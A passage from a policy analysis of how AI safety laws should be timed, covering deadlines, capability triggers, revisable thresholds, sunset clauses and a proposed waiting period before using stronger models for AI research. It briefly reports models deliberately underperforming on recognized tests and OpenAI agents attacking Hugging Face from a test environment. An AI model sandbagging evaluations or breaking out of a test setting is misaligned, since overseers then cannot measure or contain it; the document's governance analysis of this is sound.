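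The railroads finished installing the safety systems five years late, but they probably would not have finished by 2020 without a deadline. Safety investigators had recommended such systems for decades, and railroads had mostly declined to pay for them. The government was responsible for part of the delay, because a federal review of where railroads could put their radio antennas held up the work for about a year.

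### What companies do when they expect an extension

A fixed date helps a company plan. The company can hire staff, book an auditor and schedule product changes, and its managers know that competitors must do the same. Suppliers of compliance tools also know when customers will need them. Opponents of a duty with a fixed start date have to change the law to stop it. If a duty starts only when officials agree that everything is ready, it can be delayed indefinitely, because there is always something left to prepare.

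The same date can force companies to comply only on paper. If Europe had kept its August 2026 deadline, makers of high-risk systems would have had to document their compliance before there were standards for it. Some would have done useful work on data and oversight, but others would have bought documentation from a consultant and replaced it when the standards appeared. Delay makes most sense for duties like these that depend on missing standards. It makes little sense for a duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers.

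Companies also guess whether the date will hold. Suppose getting ready on time costs a company $10 million. If it waits and the date holds, a rushed job and a fine cost it $18 million. If it waits and legislators postpone the date, it pays only $6 million, because standards are available and the rules are simpler. (These numbers are invented.) With p as the chance of a postponement, waiting is cheaper on average when

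6p + 18(1 − p) < 10,

or when p is above two-thirds. A larger fine helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. If waiting costs $30 million when the date holds, the company still waits when it thinks the chance of postponement is above five in six.

Expecting a deadline to be postponed can make postponement more likely. If most companies wait to prepare, few are ready as the date approaches, and legislators find it easier to postpone the deadline than to punish a whole industry. Companies that prepared on time have then spent money their competitors saved, and the extension makes companies more confident that the next deadline will be postponed too.

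In late 2025, European companies had to choose between preparing for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and waiting for the Omnibus to postpone them. That December, William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing, because nobody could be sure that the Omnibus would pass. The advice was sensible, since the Omnibus took effect only six days before the rules were originally due to apply, but a company that ignored the advice and did nothing ended up better off. Legislators similarly postponed the EU's law against products from deforested land, first from December 2024 to December 2025 and then to December 2026. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the companies that opposed further delay.

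Legislators can make an extension conditional on progress. To get the final two years of extension for train control, a railroad had to have installed all its equipment, secured its radio frequencies and started testing by the end of 2018. Only four railroads had finished by then, but nearly all the others had done enough to apply for the extra time. In 2023, when there were too few approved bodies to certify medical devices, the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028, but only if they applied for certification by May 2024. With a conditional extension, the company in the example that does nothing would pay the $18 million whether or not legislators extended the date, so it would have no reason to wait. The Digital Omnibus, however, gave the extra time to everyone, including companies that had done nothing.

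Frontier developers are in a weaker position than railroads to demand more time. Congress could not let passenger trains stop, but a developer that misses a deadline for testing new models can usually keep selling its old ones while it catches up. The largest developers can also afford to prepare for a rule that may change.

Developers may still have reason to expect relief from a fixed deadline. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on outside audits. A developer that expects Congress to pass the Act before 2028 has the same reason to wait as a company that expects a postponement. Illinois could make waiting less tempting by requiring developers to appoint an auditor and agree on the scope of the audit during 2027.

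## Rules that start on an event instead of a date

A legislature that sets a start date has to guess when a danger will arise. It can avoid guessing by tying the duty to an event, or trigger, such as a test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can also let an agency revise the rule as models change, make the rule expire unless legislators renew it, or require developers to wait between one model and the next. Most of these options require someone to judge when a duty applies, which a fixed date does not.

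### Capability triggers

Companies' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds as triggers. The developer usually runs the test and interprets the result, as Anthropic did in November when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. A law that copied this arrangement would let each developer decide when its duties begin. An agency or outside evaluator would be more independent, but would need access to the model before the developer starts using it internally.

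Any test makes mistakes. In a made-up example, 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, and misses 2 dangerous ones. Legislators can limit the false alarms by having a quick test trigger only a longer, better one. Missed dangers are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to retest a model that passed.

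A developer can also avoid a test result that would trigger the rule. It might postpone the test, give the model too little computing time to finish the hard tasks, or stop improving the model just short of the threshold. The model's own behavior may also distort the result. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. A law can prevent some of this by requiring tests at set points, such as before a model's first internal use, and by treating an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold.

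Mehta's remedy is to make safeguards grow gradually instead of all at once, an idea he borrows from bank capital rules. For models that developers use internally, he multiplies training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomous the model is and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10^25. If its reach rises to 0.6, its score rises by a fifth, and the developer would have to do more testing and auditing. The developer therefore gains little by stopping just below any score. A bad result on a preset danger test would still tighten the controls immediately.

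A model inside a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models. This seems essential, because OpenAI's agents were in a test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Another weakness of his scale is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems, so a model's score falls as other models advance, even if the model can still help someone make a pathogen.

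A developer that disagreed with an agency's result would probably sue. American judges reviewing such a decision normally ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its conclusion, rather than redoing the science. In a 1983 case on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told them to be especially deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science. But in 2024 the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A judge might therefore accept an agency's measurements but reject its view of what the threshold means.

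The judge would need a record of which version of the model the agency tested, with what tools and how much compute. The test questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. The law would also have to specify whether the duty applies during the lawsuit. If it doesn't, the developer in the earlier examples, which loses $100 million for each week of delay, could save about $400 million by bringing a hopeless case that lasts a month.

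### Thresholds that officials can revise

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It requires the European Commission to amend that number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

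Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

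Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must report every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check. But the department can only recommend changes. A new California law normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes, so a new threshold based on the first report would usually take effect in January 2028 at the earliest.

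Europe can therefore move faster, but only if the Commission decides a change is necessary, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to update an outdated threshold. An agency might also raise a threshold under pressure from companies, a form of regulatory capture. California's slower procedure at least requires legislators to vote in public. Under either system, a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before the threshold changes. Applying the new threshold only to later training runs would be fairer to that developer, but it would not cover any dangerous model already in training.

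### Review and expiry

A review clause makes officials examine a law at set intervals, though nobody may act on the resulting report. The AI Act requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. Mehta would have officials review his reporting rules at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of danger.

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, puts more pressure on legislators because the law ends unless they renew it. But if they can't agree, the law lapses. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend security rules for high-risk chemical plants. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent, and the rules expired. The government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 plants, and two years later Congress had not restored it.

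An AI safety law could end in the same way, and companies that expected this would have a reason not to prepare. Letting only the technical details expire would be safer. For example, a required test for biological weapons could lapse after a year unless the agency renewed it, while the general duty to assess biological risk remained.

### Amodei's outline

On November 30, Dario Amodei combined several of these devices in an outline for a federal law. Amodei names five principles, which Michael Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes:

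1. Risk assessment: developers would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: the government, or third parties it licenses, would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators: they would check that safety practices work as the company describes.
4. A speed limit: developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
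5. Pacing the frontier: an agency would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, because officials could stop a training run even when no danger is imminent. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

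Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for research. He prefers to hold back models that lack safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He suggested that the federal testing center could decide when to hold models back, though it is too small to do that today.

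In June, Anthropic was willing to let a strong enough federal law override state laws on the same subjects. Amodei now wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states "free to go further in most areas" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. This rule also depends on an event, but Parekh notes that OpenAI named no one to enforce it.

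### The waiting period

The fourth principle is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the central passage. A developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

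That passage does not define which event starts the waiting period. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. But training has several stages, and a developer could keep a model in training for another month while its researchers used an earlier copy. A law could instead start the waiting period when the developer gives the agency a risk assessment of the finished model, and forbid using any copy of the model for capability research before then.

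The law would also have to define "significantly greater". Suppose it means 25% better on some agreed measure, and officials compare each model with the one before. A developer could then make three improvements of 20% each and end up with a model 73% better without having to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this.

The passage forbids one use of the model but does not require the developer to finish anything before the wait ends. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, staff can use the new model for safety and security work, but a less careful company could let the 90 days pass without doing any. Legislators could require the wait to last at least 90 days and until outside evaluators complete their tests.

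A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, but the passage lets nobody shorten it. That is probably wise, because every developer in a close race would ask for an exception. If legislators wanted an exception for national emergencies, they could require the agency to publish its reasons for granting it.

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the older one. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days delays the next model by W(1 − 1/r) days, assuming the work takes longer than the wait.

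| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The burden of waiting is therefore small when a new model helps only a little and grows as self-improvement speeds up, whereas a fixed date cannot adjust in this way.

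### Objections to the wait

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the voluntary version is hopelessly weak. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal version would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The legal waits would reach the lower end of that range only if no progress happened during them. If new models only doubled the speed of research, the legal waits would add six to nine months.

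Others think even the full 18 months would be too short. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, believes that neither wait would contain the risk and that the industry could still come dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

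Anthropic has accepted a longer delay than its 14-day wait. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the models' weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. So a leading company will slow down somewhat on its own, but Anthropic has not adopted the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to impose on everyone.

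Another complaint is that the rule would favor incumbents. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei was proposing to slow a race his company was winning. Whether the wait would protect Anthropic's lead depends on what counts as a much stronger model. If officials compared each new model with the best one in the industry, mainly the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could catch up. If they compared it with the same developer's previous model, a company in fourth place would have to wait after every big improvement, even if its new model only matched what Anthropic already sold. Comparing with the industry's best is better for competition, but it would let a careless follower improve quickly until it reached the frontier.

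Chinese developers would not have to wait. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by 45 days, four waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei says the United States can slow China in other ways, including tighter export controls, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

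The wait could also help foreign developers if an American company released its new model immediately. The company's own researchers could not use the model to improve its successor, but a Chinese laboratory with an ordinary account might be able to use it for research. To prevent this, a law would have to delay the release as well or make the company restrict how its customers use the model.

### A model that crosses the threshold in March

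Suppose that on March 1 a developer finishes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It releases the model on April 1 and sells it for two years. A law requires safeguards, such as classifiers. Legislators could make that duty start the following January, when a test shows the danger, or on the earlier of the test result and July 1.

| | Starts in January | Starts on the test result | Starts on the test result, or July 1 at the latest |
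|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds the danger | 9 months without safeguards | Safeguards from release | Safeguards from release |
| Test misses it, or the developer avoids the test | 9 months without safeguards | 24 months without safeguards | 3 months without safeguards |
| Model is actually harmless, and the test shows it | 15 months of needless safeguards | None | 21 months of needless safeguards |
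| What the enforcer must do | Check the safeguards in January | Make sure a sound test happens before release | The same, then check the safeguards in July |

The January date suits companies that want time to prepare, and an agency with few experts can enforce it. But it leaves the public exposed for nine months, even if everyone knows about the danger. If the test works, it protects the public from the first day and spares the makers of harmless models. The July date protects people even when the test would fail, but it also burdens the makers of harmless models.

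In this example, a month without safeguards on a dangerous model causes $100 million of expected harm, and safeguards cost $10 million a month and work perfectly. As before, the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The next table adds the expected harm to the cost of the safeguards to show how much depends on the test.

| | Starts in January | Starts on the test result | Starts on the test result, or July 1 at the latest |
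|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | $1,050 million | $672 million | $294 million |
| Harmless model | $150 million | $24 million | $213 million |

For dangerous models, the January date does better than the test alone if developers evade the test often enough that it catches fewer than about 63% of them. Adding the July date to the test lowers the total cost only if more than a third of new models are dangerous.

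Legislators could lower the cost of the July deadline by exempting any model that an independent evaluator has found to be below the threshold. The developer of such a model would then pay for one good test instead of 21 months of safeguards. Developers would also gain much less by avoiding the test, because from July they would need either the safeguards or a result below the threshold. The enforcer would still have to check the quality of the tests but would no longer have to prove that an untested model was dangerous.
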